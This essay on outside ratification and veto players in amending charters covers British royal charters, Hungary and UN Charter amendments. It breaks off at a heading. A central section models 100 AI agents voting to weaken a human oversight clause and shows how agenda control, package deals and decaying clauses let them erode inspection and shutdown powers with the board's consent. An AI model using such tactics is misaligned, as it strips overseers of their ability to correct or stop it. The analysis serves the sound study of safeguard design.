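# Outside ratification and veto players in amending a governing charter

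## What it means for a charter amendment to need outside consent

A charter is a group's highest set of written rules, which sets out how the group makes all its other rules. Examples include national constitutions, the founding treaties of international organisations, the certificates under which companies exist, and the royal charters of many British professional bodies. Almost all charters contain a procedure for changing their own text. Often an assembly votes, and the change takes effect if enough members agree. Under some charters, though, an actor outside the assembly must also consent.

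A charter may require outside consent for amendments because a majority that can rewrite every rule can also delete the rules that restrain it. Israel's amendment procedure does little to prevent this. George Tsebelis's *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* (2025) describes how the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, passes its Basic Laws (the country has no single written constitution) by the same procedure as any other law, so a simple majority is usually enough. A few sections require more. For instance, the Knesset needs the votes of 80 of its 120 members to extend its own term, but the members voting are the ones who would benefit from the extension.

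### A vote, then a second consent

In March 2026 the King approved a new charter text for the professional body of British pharmacists, now the Royal College of Pharmacy. The text, in the Privy Council's *Royal Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain amendments to the Supplemental Charter* (2026), sets out two stages for amendments. First, the trustees must pass a resolution and the members must confirm it in a ballot by at least two-thirds of those voting. The change then takes effect only when the monarch approves it "in Council", meaning at a meeting of the Privy Council, the body of ministers and other senior figures that formally advises the Crown.

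The College's members are the voting body, the assembly whose vote adopts a proposed amendment. Outside ratification is the requirement that someone else then approve it, and here the ratifier is the King in Council. If either the members or the ratifier rejects the amendment, the status quo (the existing text) stays in force, so both are veto players. That term comes from Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and covers any individual or collective actor who must agree to a change in the status quo. Ratifiers with a real power to refuse are only one kind of veto player, since the term also covers voting bodies such as the College's members. Rigidity is how hard the amendment rule makes it to change the text. Tsebelis's *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021) equates it with the stringency of the rule.

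Ministers decide in practice whether a royal charter can be amended, although the monarch formally approves the change, under the procedure set out in the Privy Council Office's *Amending a Royal Charter or Byelaws* (2025). A chartered body should submit its draft before its members vote. Officials send the draft to advisers in the relevant government departments for an informal review, which takes four to eight weeks. After the members vote, the body submits the sealed resolution for a second review of similar length, in which the responsible Secretary of State decides whether to recommend approval. The text then goes to the King at a meeting held about once a month. The Office warns that an amendment its advisers have not seen always risks refusal, even after a valid vote. It also tells bodies to word their resolutions so that the Privy Council can ask for changes without requiring another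 vote.

The ratifier therefore has much of its influence before the vote, when the body amending its charter drops or rewrites whatever the advisers dislike. Even if the ratifier has formally refused few amendments, its veto may have affected what was put to a vote.

This power is still limited. According to the Privy Council Office's *Frequently Asked Questions on Royal Charters*, the Council looks for consistency with public policy and some public benefit, and it can act only on changes that a chartered body submits. The Crown can therefore use this power to block changes to a chartered body's rules, but not to impose them. Nor can the Council withhold approval of one change to extract an unrelated one; a body treated that way could take the Council to court.

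### Why a higher threshold is a different kind of protection

The most common way to protect a charter is to require more votes from the same assembly. Böckenförde (2017), in *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, finds that thresholds in national constitutions range from half the members plus one to four-fifths, with three-fifths and two-thirds the most common. These thresholds are meant to make a government bargain with its opponents, since it will normally fall short on its own. This works only while the opponents have enough votes to block an amendment.

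Hungary's parliament can amend the constitution, the Fundamental Law, on its own with the votes of two-thirds of its members. Beáta Bakó points out in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) that five elections in a row have each given one party that share. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used its majority to pass fifteen amendments in fourteen years. It also changed the electoral system in ways that favoured the largest party, which made it easier to win two-thirds again. In April 2026 Fidesz lost to the opposition party Tisza, which won 141 of the 199 seats with 53% of the vote, as ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* reports, and gained the same power to amend the constitution.

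Tisza has already used its power to amend Hungary's Fundamental Law. In June 2026 parliament passed a sixteenth amendment, which bars Orbán from ever being prime minister again. The president must sign amendments unless certain specific grounds exist, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026), so the signature does not count as ratification.

A majority large enough to meet a threshold can also lower it. *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists subjects, including pensions, that parliament moved in 2026 from laws needing a two-thirds majority to ordinary legislation. Bakó had argued for roughly this change, saying that the special majority no longer forced anyone to compromise. For the few matters that do need protecting, Bakó mostly proposes approval from outside parliament. Voters would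 approve electoral laws in a referendum, and local governments would have to agree before the central government took powers from them.

Outside ratification requires the consent of an actor outside the body, which no number of votes inside it can replace. A voting threshold only requires enough members to agree, so it can't block a change that nearly all of them support. In June 2023, members of the IET, a British engineering body, voted on six sets of changes to its charter and bye-laws. The IET's *Resolutions carried at Special General Meeting* (2023) reports that 9,859 members voted and that support ranged from 96.7% to 98.0%. No threshold in ordinary use would have stopped those resolutions, but all six still needed the Privy Council's approval, as they would have even with unanimous support.

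A requirement for outside consent binds the members only if it also covers changes to itself. Otherwise the members could remove the ratification clause by their own vote and then pass any amendment they liked. The British charters prevent this. The pharmacists' rule applies to "any of the provisions" of the charter, including the amendment clause. The accountants' charter, ACCA's *Royal Charter*, goes further by providing that its amendment article continues to apply to the charter as amended.

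### Unamendable clauses and courts

A drafter who trusts no future majority can forbid amendment. Böckenförde counts more than 70 constitutions with at least one clause that nobody may change, such as basic human rights in Germany or the republican form of government in France. In theory, this is stronger than any veto, but if the clause turns out to be a mistake, no one has the authority to fix it short of replacing the whole constitution. Outside ratification leaves the clause open to change but requires a second actor to judge whether the change is a good one. Another compromise is the entrenched clause, which is harder to amend than the ordinary rules. South Africa protects its founding principles this way, requiring three-quarters of the National Assembly to amend them instead of the two-thirds needed for most of the constitution, though a large enough majority can still meet that threshold.

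Unamendable provisions also need someone to enforce them, usually a court, and the court may fail to do so. The Honduran constitution limited presidential terms and prohibited any amendment of the limit. Tsebelis (2025) recounts in *Introduction* that the constitutional court, under extreme pressure from the president, ruled the limit itself unconstitutional. Courts have also blocked attempts to extend presidential terms. In Colombia, President Álvaro Uribe obtained an amendment that allowed two consecutive terms, and the Constitutional Court upheld it. But when his supporters sought a third term, the court struck down the planned referendum, holding that the procedure was defective and that the change would replace the constitution rather than amend it.

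Colombia's court refused the amendment, as a ratifier might have, but it had to do so on legal grounds. Judges decide whether the voting body followed the procedure and stayed within its powers, while a ratifier decides whether the amendment is a good idea and may reject one that is lawful. The Privy Council Office makes the same distinction in *Can I complain to the Privy Council about a Chartered Body?*, which explains that the Council is part of the executive and "not a Court", and that only courts can rule on fact or law. A charter can have both kinds of check, and a court may then review the ratifier's actions as well as the voting body's.

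### How far outside the ratifier stands

The Privy Council is a clear case because it takes no part in the members' ballot. The American states are nearly as clear. Congress proposes an amendment by two-thirds of each chamber, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. State legislatures have no vote in Congress, but they can block what it proposes. Both chambers passed the Equal Rights Amendment, on equality between the sexes, by the required two-thirds in 1971 and 1972, but too few states ratified it in time. Ratification takes 38 of the fifty states, so any thirteen together can block an amendment, but no single state can.

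However, an outside ratifier with the legal power to refuse a unanimous assembly may not be independent enough to use it. Mexico has a similar rule, requiring approval by two-thirds of both chambers and then a majority of the states. Yet Tsebelis's *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025) gives Mexico before 1994 as the example of a country where one party, the PRI, could amend the constitution at will. The PRI also dominated the states.

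The distinction between inside and outside consent is less clear at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopts an amendment to the UN Charter, and member states then ratify it at home. Under Article 108, the ratifying states must include all five permanent members of the Security Council. The two steps are distinct. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* gives 17 December 1963 as the date the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen, and 31 August 1965 as the date the change came into force. But the permanent members, which can each veto an amendment at ratification, also vote in the Assembly like every other member, so they are only partly outside. Who decides within each state does change between the steps, since a diplomat casts the vote in New York and a legislature may have to approve the ratification.

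The European Union has a similar arrangement. The governments of the member states agree on a change to the treaties, and Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union then requires every state to ratify it by its own constitutional procedure, through parliament or a popular vote. How far this second consent comes from outside the government depends on the country. A government that has just signed a treaty usually commands a majority in its own parliament, so parliamentary ratification often comes from much the same people who agreed to the change, while a referendum leaves the decision to voters.

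### An assembly of 100 agents

The same parts appear in a much simpler hypothetical body of 100 AI agents, software systems that plan and carry out tasks for people, working under a shared charter. This arrangement is simpler than the agent charters researchers have proposed. Amending any clause takes a majority of all agents, or 51 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. An oversight clause secures human powers over the agents, such as inspecting their work, correcting them or shutting them down. The agents answer to human principals, the people and organisations they act for, but the principals have no votes in the assembly.

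Currently, 51 agents can delete the oversight clause. A two-thirds threshold would raise that to 67, and a four-fifths threshold to 80. A higher threshold helps more when the agents vote differently from one another. If they all run on the same model and read the clause the same way, a proposal that wins 51 votes may well win 100, and the threshold hardly matters. Making the clause unamendable would prevent its deletion, but it would also stop the principals from agreeing to fix the clause if it turned out to be badly drafted.

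If a board of human principals must ratify any amendment before it takes effect, the board can keep the clause in place even when all 100 agents vote to delete it. The board cannot rewrite the charter alone, because it can ratify only what the agents have adopted. As in the human cases, this check depends on two conditions. The agents must not control who sits on the board, or its veto will be as ineffective as that of the Mexican states under the PRI. Repealing the ratification requirement must also require the board's approval.

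The veto protects only the charter's text, so the example has to assume that the agents follow whatever charter is in force. Tsebelis likewise limits his statistical work to democracies, because elsewhere the people in power may ignore the written constitution.

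## How a veto player changes which amendments can pass

The human board's veto stops the agents from deleting the oversight clause and also affects milder amendments, including ones that would strengthen the clause. Tsebelis developed veto player theory to compare how easily political systems change their laws, and the same reasoning works for charters.

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) defines the "winset" of the status quo as the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to it. Only these alternatives can pass. If the winset is empty, the existing rule stays. Otherwise, change is possible but may not happen, since nobody is obliged to propose it. The theory is therefore better at predicting which amendments will fail than which will pass.

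Finding the winset requires an assumption about the players' preferences. The usual one is that each player has an ideal point, the rule they would choose if they could decide alone, and prefers whichever of two rules is closer to it.

### One clause and one ratifier

Suppose we rate the strength of the oversight clause from 0 to 10. At 0, humans have no power over the agents, and at 10, they can inspect or stop anything at any time. If the 100 agents line up from the weakest preferred oversight to the strongest, the fiftieth and fifty-first both want 2, so their median preference is 2. The board's ideal is 7, and the clause now stands at 6.

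Without the board, the clause falls to 2, because at least 51 agents want 2 or less and all of them prefer 2 to 6. It then stays at 2, because at least 51 agents would vote against any higher number and at least 51 against any lower one. On a single issue like this, a majority of the agents prefers one rule to another exactly when the median agent does, so we can treat the whole assembly as one player with an ideal of 2.

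If the board must ratify, a proposal also has to satisfy the board, whose ideal is 7. The agents' median prefers anything below 6 to the existing rule at 6. The board prefers anything between 6 and 8, since those rules are less than one point from its ideal. No rule is in both ranges, so the clause stays at 6.

The same happens to every rule from 2 to 7. The board refuses to lower the rule because that moves it away from 7, and the agents refuse to raise it because that moves it away from 2. This range is the gridlock interval, the set of existing rules that no proposal can change. Political scientists often apply the idea to the US Congress. In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel argues that gridlock is normal there even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because a bill needs more than a simple majority to survive a filibuster or a veto.

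Tsebelis calls the provisions that cannot be changed the core of a constitution. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, he stresses that the core depends on the actors' preferences as well as on the amendment rule. A protected clause can therefore become open to amendment when an actor changes their mind, even if the rule stays the same.

A higher voting threshold also creates a gridlock interval, but its width depends on how much the voters disagree. Tsebelis imagines seven legislators with ideals at the whole numbers from 1 to 7. If an amendment needs five votes, rules from 3 to 5 can't be changed, and if it needs six, rules from 2 to 6 can't. For the 100 agents, a threshold of 67 votes protects the rules between the ideals of the thirty-fourth and sixty-seventh agents. If those ideals are 1.5 and 3, a clause at 6 can still fall to 3. If all the agents want exactly 2,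 the threshold protects only a rule at 2. The board's veto keeps the clause at 6 in both cases.

When an amendment needs a majority of all agents, abstentions raise the share of voters who must agree. If a third of the agents do not vote, about three-quarters of the rest must agree. Tsebelis gives the European Parliament as a real example. Some of its decisions need a majority of all members, many of whom are often away, so its leaders moved floor votes to Wednesdays and campaigned against absenteeism.

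### When a second ratifier matters

Adding a veto player never makes more amendments possible. An amendment that passes with the new player's consent must still have everyone else's, so the new player can only shrink the winset (the set of amendments that can pass) or leave it unchanged. *Decision Making in Political Systems* makes this the first proposition of the theory.

If a second human body with an ideal of 5 must also ratify amendments, the same amendments can still pass. The agents and the board agree to lower the clause only when it is above 7, and to raise it only when it is below 2. In both cases, any new rule they both accept is closer to 5 than the old one, so the second body accepts it too. For instance, if the clause is at 8, the board accepts only rules between 6 and 8, and the second body would accept anything between 2 and 8.

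Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a veto player whose ideal lies among those of the others has no effect on which changes are possible. The rule also holds with several issues at once. To see why, suppose all the existing players prefer some change X to the status quo, but a newcomer prefers the status quo. A line divides the points closer to X from the points closer to the status quo. The existing players' ideals are all on X's side of that line and the newcomer's is on the other, so the newcomer's ideal cannot lie among theirs.

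Adding a second body with an ideal of 9 widens the gridlock interval from 2–7 to 2–9, because that body refuses to lower any rule at 9 or below. A clause at 8, which the agents and the board would have agreed to weaken, can no longer be changed.

The number of ratifiers is a poor guide to how well they protect a charter, because a veto adds protection only when its holder disagrees with those proposing the change. The Mexican states' veto added nothing under the PRI because the states wanted what Congress wanted. The same office's veto can also gain or lose importance. In France, government ordinances need the president's signature, which hardly matters when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. But when the right won parliament under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws,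 which he could not veto.

### Why the board cannot strengthen the clause

Suppose new risks come to light and the board's ideal moves from 7 to 9. The board now thinks a clause at 6 is much too weak. But any increase would still move the clause away from the agents' median of 2, so the agents vote it down and the clause stays at 6. The board's new opinion only widens the gridlock interval, from 2–7 to 2–9.

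The agents can block an amendment because their vote, like the outside ratifier's, is a veto. If an amendment needs the consent of two actors, the one who likes the existing rule better decides whether it changes. One-way ratification, which waives outside consent for amendments that strengthen a clause, does not stop the agents from refusing such an amendment.

Even a large change of opinion may have little effect. Tsebelis takes the seven legislators again and moves most of them to the right, three of them further right than any legislator stood before. If five votes are necessary, only a small part of the old gridlock interval opens up to change. If six are necessary, nothing can change, because the second legislator from the left has not moved and no amendment can pass without that vote.

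A clause can also become weaker without any amendment. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, study what happens when the text of a law stays fixed while the world changes. One of their examples is the American tax treatment of "carried interest", which began as a way to encourage investment in real estate. Without any change in the rule, it became a legal basis for private equity and venture capital managers to pay a lower tax rate on their fees. In their model, the outcome of a policy is the policy plus an outside shock. For example, an oversight clause written at 6 might give humans the right to read the agents' logs. If the agents start producing far more logs than anyone can read, the clause may give only as much real control as a clause at 4 used to. The board would like to correct this, but 4 is inside the gridlock interval, so the agents can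 refuse. The board's veto therefore protects the wording of the clause better than it protects the oversight humans actually have.

Callander and Krehbiel also find that two deadlocked sides may both agree to let a separate agency adjust the rule as conditions change. They assume that a player's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, so unpredictable swings raise everyone's average loss. Suppose outside events are equally likely to raise or lower the real strength of a clause at 6 by one point. For the agents, at 2, a steady 6 means a loss of 16, while an even chance of 5 or 7 means an average loss of 17. For the board, at 7, the loss rises from 1 to 2. Both would gain from an office that kept oversight at 6, even though they cannot agree on any other number, but both would have to trust the office to aim for 6. Callander and Krehbiel add that legislators usually don't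 remove the swings completely, because those who control the agenda use the negotiation to gain something at the others' expense.

### Who writes the proposal

So far the clause has been somewhere in the gridlock interval, where it makes no difference who proposes amendments. Suppose instead that cautious drafters set it at 8. The agents and the board would both like it lower. The board wants 7, so it prefers any rule between 6 and 8 to keeping 8. If only the agents can make proposals, they offer a rule just above 6, and the board accepts it because the only alternative is 8.

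In this case the agents are the agenda setter, the actor who decides which proposal the others must accept or refuse. The standard analysis is Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They studied local referendums in which officials who want the largest possible budget propose a level of spending, and voters can only approve or reject it. Voters cannot hold out for their preferred amount, because only the officials can propose one. So the officials propose the largest budget that a majority will still prefer to what follows a rejection.

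Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that the worse the status quo is for the voters, the more the officials can get. In Oregon, one of their examples, school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above an amount that state law derived from the district's 1916 finances, and in many districts that amount was zero. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a lower fallback amount would spend more, because a "no" vote would do more damage to the schools. For the same reason, they warned that zero-base budgeting, which would make agencies justify their whole budget afresh, could lead to higher spending on programmes nobody was willing to close.

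An oversight clause that starts out stronger than the board wants can therefore end up weaker than one that starts out moderate. The table shows where the clause ends up from each starting point when the agents' median is at 2 and the board is at 7.

| Existing rule | Agents vote, no ratifier | Board must ratify, agents propose | Both must agree, board proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | just under 4 |
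| 1 | 2 | 2 | just under 3 |
| 2 to 7 | 2 | no change | no change |
| 8 | 2 | just above 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | just above 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | just above 4 | 7 |

If the drafters write 10 to leave a margin of safety, the clause falls to just above 4, because the board will accept a rule almost three points below its ideal to get rid of the 10. If they write 7, the clause stays at 7. Exaggerating an oversight clause is therefore a bad idea when the agents control proposals, unless another ratifier wants the stronger version. For example, a second body with an ideal of 9 would stop a clause at 10 from falling below 8.

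Changes in the board's opinion cause a similar problem. Suppose the clause is at 6 and reassuring test results move the board's ideal from 7 to 5. The board wants only a small relaxation, but it now accepts anything above 4, so the agents propose a rule just above 4 and get it. If the board later wants more oversight and its ideal returns to 7, the clause stays where it is because the agents refuse to raise it. Over many years, a board whose views go up and down could lose much of the clause while approving every step.

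*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) finds in Livy's history of Rome an early account of how weak a veto is without the power to propose. Livy describes the tribunes of the plebs as objects of contempt because they had "only the right of protesting by their veto" while the other party held executive power. Tsebelis adds that agenda control matters less as the winset (the set of proposals that can defeat the status quo) gets smaller, and doesn't matter when nothing can pass.

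The Privy Council is in a somewhat better position than the board in this example because, besides having a veto, it reviews drafts early and so has some influence over the proposal.

### Packages that cover two issues

One amendment can change a charter's rules on several subjects. When a vote covers more than one issue, majority rule alone rarely has a stable result. Tsebelis and Jeannette Money's *Bicameralism* (1997) explains why, using a result Charles Plott proved in 1967. A rule is safe from every majority only if it is at one member's ideal point and all the other members form pairs with exactly opposed interests, which almost never happens. Usually some majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C, so the agents could keep amending their charter from A to B to C and back to A.

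When an outside ratifier acts as a single player, at least one charter is stable, the one that matches the ratifier's ideal on every issue. The ratifier would reject any amendment to that charter, however many issues it covered, because any change would move the charter away from what the ratifier wants. *The Core of the Constitution* (Hammond and Miller, 1987) shows more generally that an executive veto and a second legislative chamber tend to make outcomes stable in the American system, while Congress's power to override the veto tends to undo this stability.

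This protection holds only if the charter matches the ratifier's wishes on every issue. If it doesn't, the agents can offer an improvement on one issue in return for a concession on another.

Suppose the charter also governs how much of their capacity the agents spend on the board's own projects. The oversight clause is at 6, and each point of distance from a player's ideal reduces that player's payoff by one unit. The agents propose a single amendment that lowers oversight to 3 and gives the board's projects priority. The board would reject the cut in oversight on its own, because it would lose 3 as the clause moved from one point below its ideal to four. But it gains 4 from the priority for its projects, so it is better off by 1 and ratifies the amendment. The agents gain 3 from the lower oversight and lose 2 from the priority, so they are also better off by 1.

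The agents can do even better if they know what the board wants. Priority for its projects is worth 4 to the board, so it will give up anything less than 4 on oversight in exchange. That lets the agents lower the clause to just above 2, almost exactly what they would have chosen without a ratifier. Even if the clause started at 7, the board's ideal, the board would accept a cut to just above 3 for the same benefit. One possible remedy is a single-subject rule, which would put each issue to the board separately.

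If only the board's interests are at stake, one could fairly say that nobody has cheated it, because it made a trade it considered worthwhile. But if the oversight clause also protects people who get nothing out of the projects, the board is giving away protection that belongs partly to them.

An outdated clause gives the agents a similar opportunity. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* examines policies that fit the world less well over time, and finds that this overturns the usual account of gridlock. Suppose the oversight clause refers to monitoring tools that no longer exist, which leaves both the board and the agents 2 units worse off until somebody updates it. With the clause at 6, the board is now 3 units short of what it wants, 1 because of the clause's strength and 2 because of its age. The agents can offer an updated version at just above 4, and the board will accept. If the clause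 were not outdated, the board would reject any version below 6.

Extra ratifiers are also more useful when there are more issues. With oversight as the only issue, a second human body with an ideal of 5 added nothing, because its ideal lay between the agents' and the board's. If that body gets no benefit from the board's projects, it judges the package on oversight alone. It refuses to move the clause from 6 to 3, because 3 is two points from its ideal and 6 is only one. It would also refuse any other rule of 4 or below. A ratifier that seems redundant when oversight is considered alone can therefore block a trade that the others would make, if the agents have nothing to offer it.

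With two issues, it is also less accurate to treat the agents as a single player. Several majorities can form among them, and one may accept a small change that a single player at the centre of the group would refuse. Tsebelis bounds this error using the "yolk", a central region of each voting body whose radius *r* is usually small. If the status quo is at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk, every alternative that a majority prefers lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. If all the agents want the same thing, *r* is zero and the assembly behaves exactly like one player. Tsebelis uses the same reasoning to explain why President Clinton's large health care plan failed in Congress while smaller changes were later possible.

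### What the model assumes

These results depend on simplifying assumptions. Brown (2012), writing about the vetoes of American governors, lists the usual ones: players care only about outcomes, have symmetrical preferences, know each other's preferences and the status quo, and bargain once over a single issue. The packages came from dropping the single-issue assumption, and some of the others matter just as much for a human ratifier.

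When the clause is at 8, the agents can offer a rule just above 6 only because they know the board's ideal is 7. If they thought it was 7.5, they would expect the board to refuse anything below 7 and would offer a rule just above 7, almost exactly what the board wants. So the board gains if it can appear somewhat stricter than it is. To be convincing, it may have to refuse an offer it prefers to the current clause. The model rules this out by assuming that everyone votes sincerely, for whichever of the two rules they prefer. A board that deals with the same agents for years has good reason to vote strategically, but over those years the agents would also learn what it really accepts.

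Ganghof's (2003) review of research on veto players describes the basic idea as simple and plausible: actors with a veto use it to stop policies that go against their interests. But those interests are also hard to observe from outside. When Tsebelis tests the theory on national constitutions, he measures only the amendment rules, because the actors' preferences vary with the subject of each amendment.

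The model also assumes that agreements hold once made. Agents who could ignore the charter would not need to bargain with the board, and the board would be foolish to give up oversight in exchange for work it could not make the agents deliver. If the agents then failed to deliver, the board could not restore the old clause without their consent.

Finally, Tsebelis leaves out favours that are not part of the proposal, such as a promise to give way later on another matter. He does so because, if the theory allowed for them, almost any outcome could be acceptable to everyone, and we could no longer say which amendments a veto blocks. He does not claim that such deals never happen. A rule about what one amendment may contain would not stop them, since the favour never appears in the text that the board ratifies.

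## The permanent members' veto over UN Charter amendments

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any amendment to the Charter of the United Nations. They are the permanent members of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body that can order sanctions and authorise military force. The General Assembly, to which every member state belongs, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 108 of the Charter gives the five their veto over amendments, which is separate from their veto over the Council's ordinary decisions under Article 27.

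### How an amendment passes

Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, sets out two stages for amending the Charter. In the first, no state has a veto, and two thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for the amendment. That means 129 of the 193 members, however many attend.

Then two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members, must ratify the amendment, each by its own constitutional procedure. Any permanent member, or any 65 members together, can therefore block an amendment by doing nothing. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators could block an amendment that every other member had ratified.

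An amendment that passes both stages binds every member, including those that voted against it or never ratified it. Honduras, for example, ratified the 1963 amendments only in October 1968, three years after they took effect. The amendment rule can therefore bind any member against its will except a permanent one.

Article 109 allows a conference to replace the Assembly as the body that votes on amendments, but the ratification requirement is the same as under Article 108. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference to review the whole Charter. The permanent members cannot veto the call, since the votes of nine of the ten elected members would be enough. Each state would have one vote at the conference, which could recommend changes by a two-thirds majority. Those changes would then need ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including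 all five permanent members of the Council. The conference might still be useful as a place to negotiate a package covering many issues.

The UN has never held such a conference. The Charter made it easier to call one at the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, by requiring only a simple majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven Council members. The Assembly agreed to hold a conference at a suitable time and set up a committee to arrange it. Eight years later, the committee still thought that international circumstances were not right, according to the verbatim record in the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963).

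### Three rounds of amendment

Member states have amended the Charter in three rounds, listed in the table below with the United Nations' dates. The Economic and Social Council coordinates the UN's economic and social work.

| Articles | Change | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 27 and 61 | Security Council enlarged from 11 seats to 15, and the votes it needs for a decision raised from 7 to 9; Economic and Social Council enlarged from 18 to 27 | 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 |
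| 109 | Security Council votes needed to call a review conference raised from 7 to 9 | 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 |
| 61 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 to 54 | 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 |

None of these amendments took any power from the permanent members, and no amendment has taken effect since 1973.

The second round corrected a number in Article 109. In 1963 the Assembly had raised the Security Council's majority from seven to nine but left the old figure in that article. The UN General Assembly's *Amendment to Article 109 of the Charter of the United Nations* (1966) gives the earlier change as the reason for the correction. Nobody had much reason to oppose it, yet it took two and a half years. The veto does not account for all of that delay. In the UN's list of ratifications, France was the last of the five permanent members to ratify, on 18 October 1967,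 and almost eight more months passed before Botswana's ratification completed the required two thirds.

### How the Security Council grew

The founders designed the Security Council for an organisation of 51 states. By April 1965 it had 114, and most of the new members were former colonies. According to Johnson's (1965) *Special Message to the Senate on Amendments to the United Nations Charter*, the number of African and Asian members rose from 13 to 61 in that time. Yet those states held only two of the six elected seats and shared a third seat with Eastern Europe. Countries competed so fiercely for the seats that the Assembly had begun to split two-year terms between rival candidates. Schwelb (1965), in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, lists five such cases, including a term that Poland served in 1960 and Turkey in 1961.

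In 1963 the Latin American states proposed a Security Council of 13 members, and the United States was ready to vote for it. African and Asian states wanted more seats. The two groups agreed on 15 during a committee meeting on 16 December, and the General Assembly adopted the text the next day by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions; 76 votes in favour were needed. The enlargement of the Economic and Social Council passed by 96 to 11, with 5 abstentions.

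Only one permanent member voted to enlarge the Security Council. The votes below come from the Assembly's roll calls, and the ratification dates come from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*. The Republic of China, the government that had retreated to Taiwan in 1949, held the Chinese seat at the time.

| Permanent member | Security Council | Economic and Social Council | Ratified both |
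|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | Against | 10 February 1965 |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | Abstained | 4 June 1965 |
| Republic of China | For | Abstained | 2 August 1965 |
| France | Against | Against | 24 August 1965 |
| United States | Abstained | Abstained | 31 August 1965 |

Immediately after the vote, the Soviet delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, told the Assembly that no permanent member had supported the resolutions. The roll call shows that one, the Republic of China, had. Fedorenko presumably did not count it, because the Soviet Union recognised only the People's Republic in Beijing, which had no seat at the UN.

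### Why all five ratified

The Soviet Union said it voted against the enlargement because of China. Fedorenko said it supported more seats for Africa and Asia, but that no amendment could be lawful without the consent of the People's Republic, and that Beijing had told Moscow it preferred to redistribute the existing seats. Albania's delegate, siding with Beijing, accused him of distorting the Chinese position and said Beijing had only declined to commit itself to anything the UN did in its absence. Lau (2003), in *United Nations Security Council Expansion*, reports that Beijing approved the enlargement right after the vote. That removed the Soviet Union's stated objection, and the Soviet Union became the first of the five permanent members to ratify. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in hearings printed as *United Nations Charter Amendments*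 (1965), that Moscow had never explained its change of mind. He attributed the change to Soviet relations with African and Asian governments.

The British and American delegates had said they needed more time. According to the UN General Assembly's *Special Political Committee, 429th Meeting* (1963), the British delegate thought the special responsibility of the five permanent members under Article 108 called for "a position of reserve". The American delegate said that at the previous meeting, when supporters of a Council of 15 were still divided, he would have had to vote against it. Rusk later told the senators that one main reason for abstaining was that there had been no chance to consult them. The Senate committee's chairman, William Fulbright, called this "unusual deference to the Senate" and said he had never heard of it before.

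France's delegate also complained of haste and wanted a decision that everyone could accept. Press reports cited by Lau suggest that Charles de Gaulle's government also did not want a bigger Council to dilute the influence of the five permanent members. By June 1965 French politicians saw an advantage in enlargement. Schwelb quotes the rapporteur of the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee, who expected a Council with more African and Asian members to regain prestige and counterbalance a General Assembly that had taken on too much.

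Refusing was also becoming less attractive to the United States. The Assembly elects the non-permanent members, and African and Asian states now made up more than half of it. If the Council stayed at 11, Rusk warned, they would "move in rapidly" on seats that Europeans and Latin Americans regarded as their own. Washington would lose little from enlargement by comparison. It would keep its veto, and Rusk calculated that with the support of the other Western and Latin American members it would need only one African or Asian vote to reach the new majority of nine.

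The Assembly set the agenda and, like the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's work on school budgets, gained from an unattractive status quo. The United States had been willing to support 13 seats, but the Assembly offered 15, and the old Council of 11 was becoming harder to accept. The permanent members could have refused and held out for 13, but they would then have had to tell some sixty African and Asian governments that they had blocked a reform all five claimed to favour in principle.

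Several delegates in 1963 had counted on the great powers being able to change course after the vote. Algeria's delegate asked them to abstain if they could not vote in favour, because a formal "no" would make it harder for their governments and parliaments to change position later. When the Soviet Union and France appealed for a postponement, Ethiopia's delegate insisted on a vote, and Egypt's said that negotiations should come afterwards, to create the right conditions for ratification. Even the two permanent members that voted against later ratified. The twenty months between adoption and ratification gave each of the five time to reconsider. By the middle of June 1965 some 76 states had ratified, so the governments still holding out could see that only their consent was missing.

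A permanent member, unlike the Privy Council, is free to use its veto to bargain over something unrelated. The Soviet Union tied enlargement to a UN seat for Beijing. Lau adds that Republican senators in Washington delayed ratification because the Soviet Union had not paid its share of UN peacekeeping costs. Neither attempt achieved much, since Beijing did not get its seat until 1971 and the United States stopped pressing for the money.

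The amendments also raised the question of who could ratify for China, which the governments involved preferred to leave open. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary told the UN that the Taiwan government's ratification had no legal force. Taken strictly, this meant that only four permanent members had consented and that the amendments had failed. The three governments avoided that conclusion by noting that Beijing did not object. Schwelb's *The 1963/1965 Amendments to the Charter of the United Nations* (1966) points out that the Soviet mission never claimed that the amendments were not in force.

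### Does the veto explain why the Council has not grown since?

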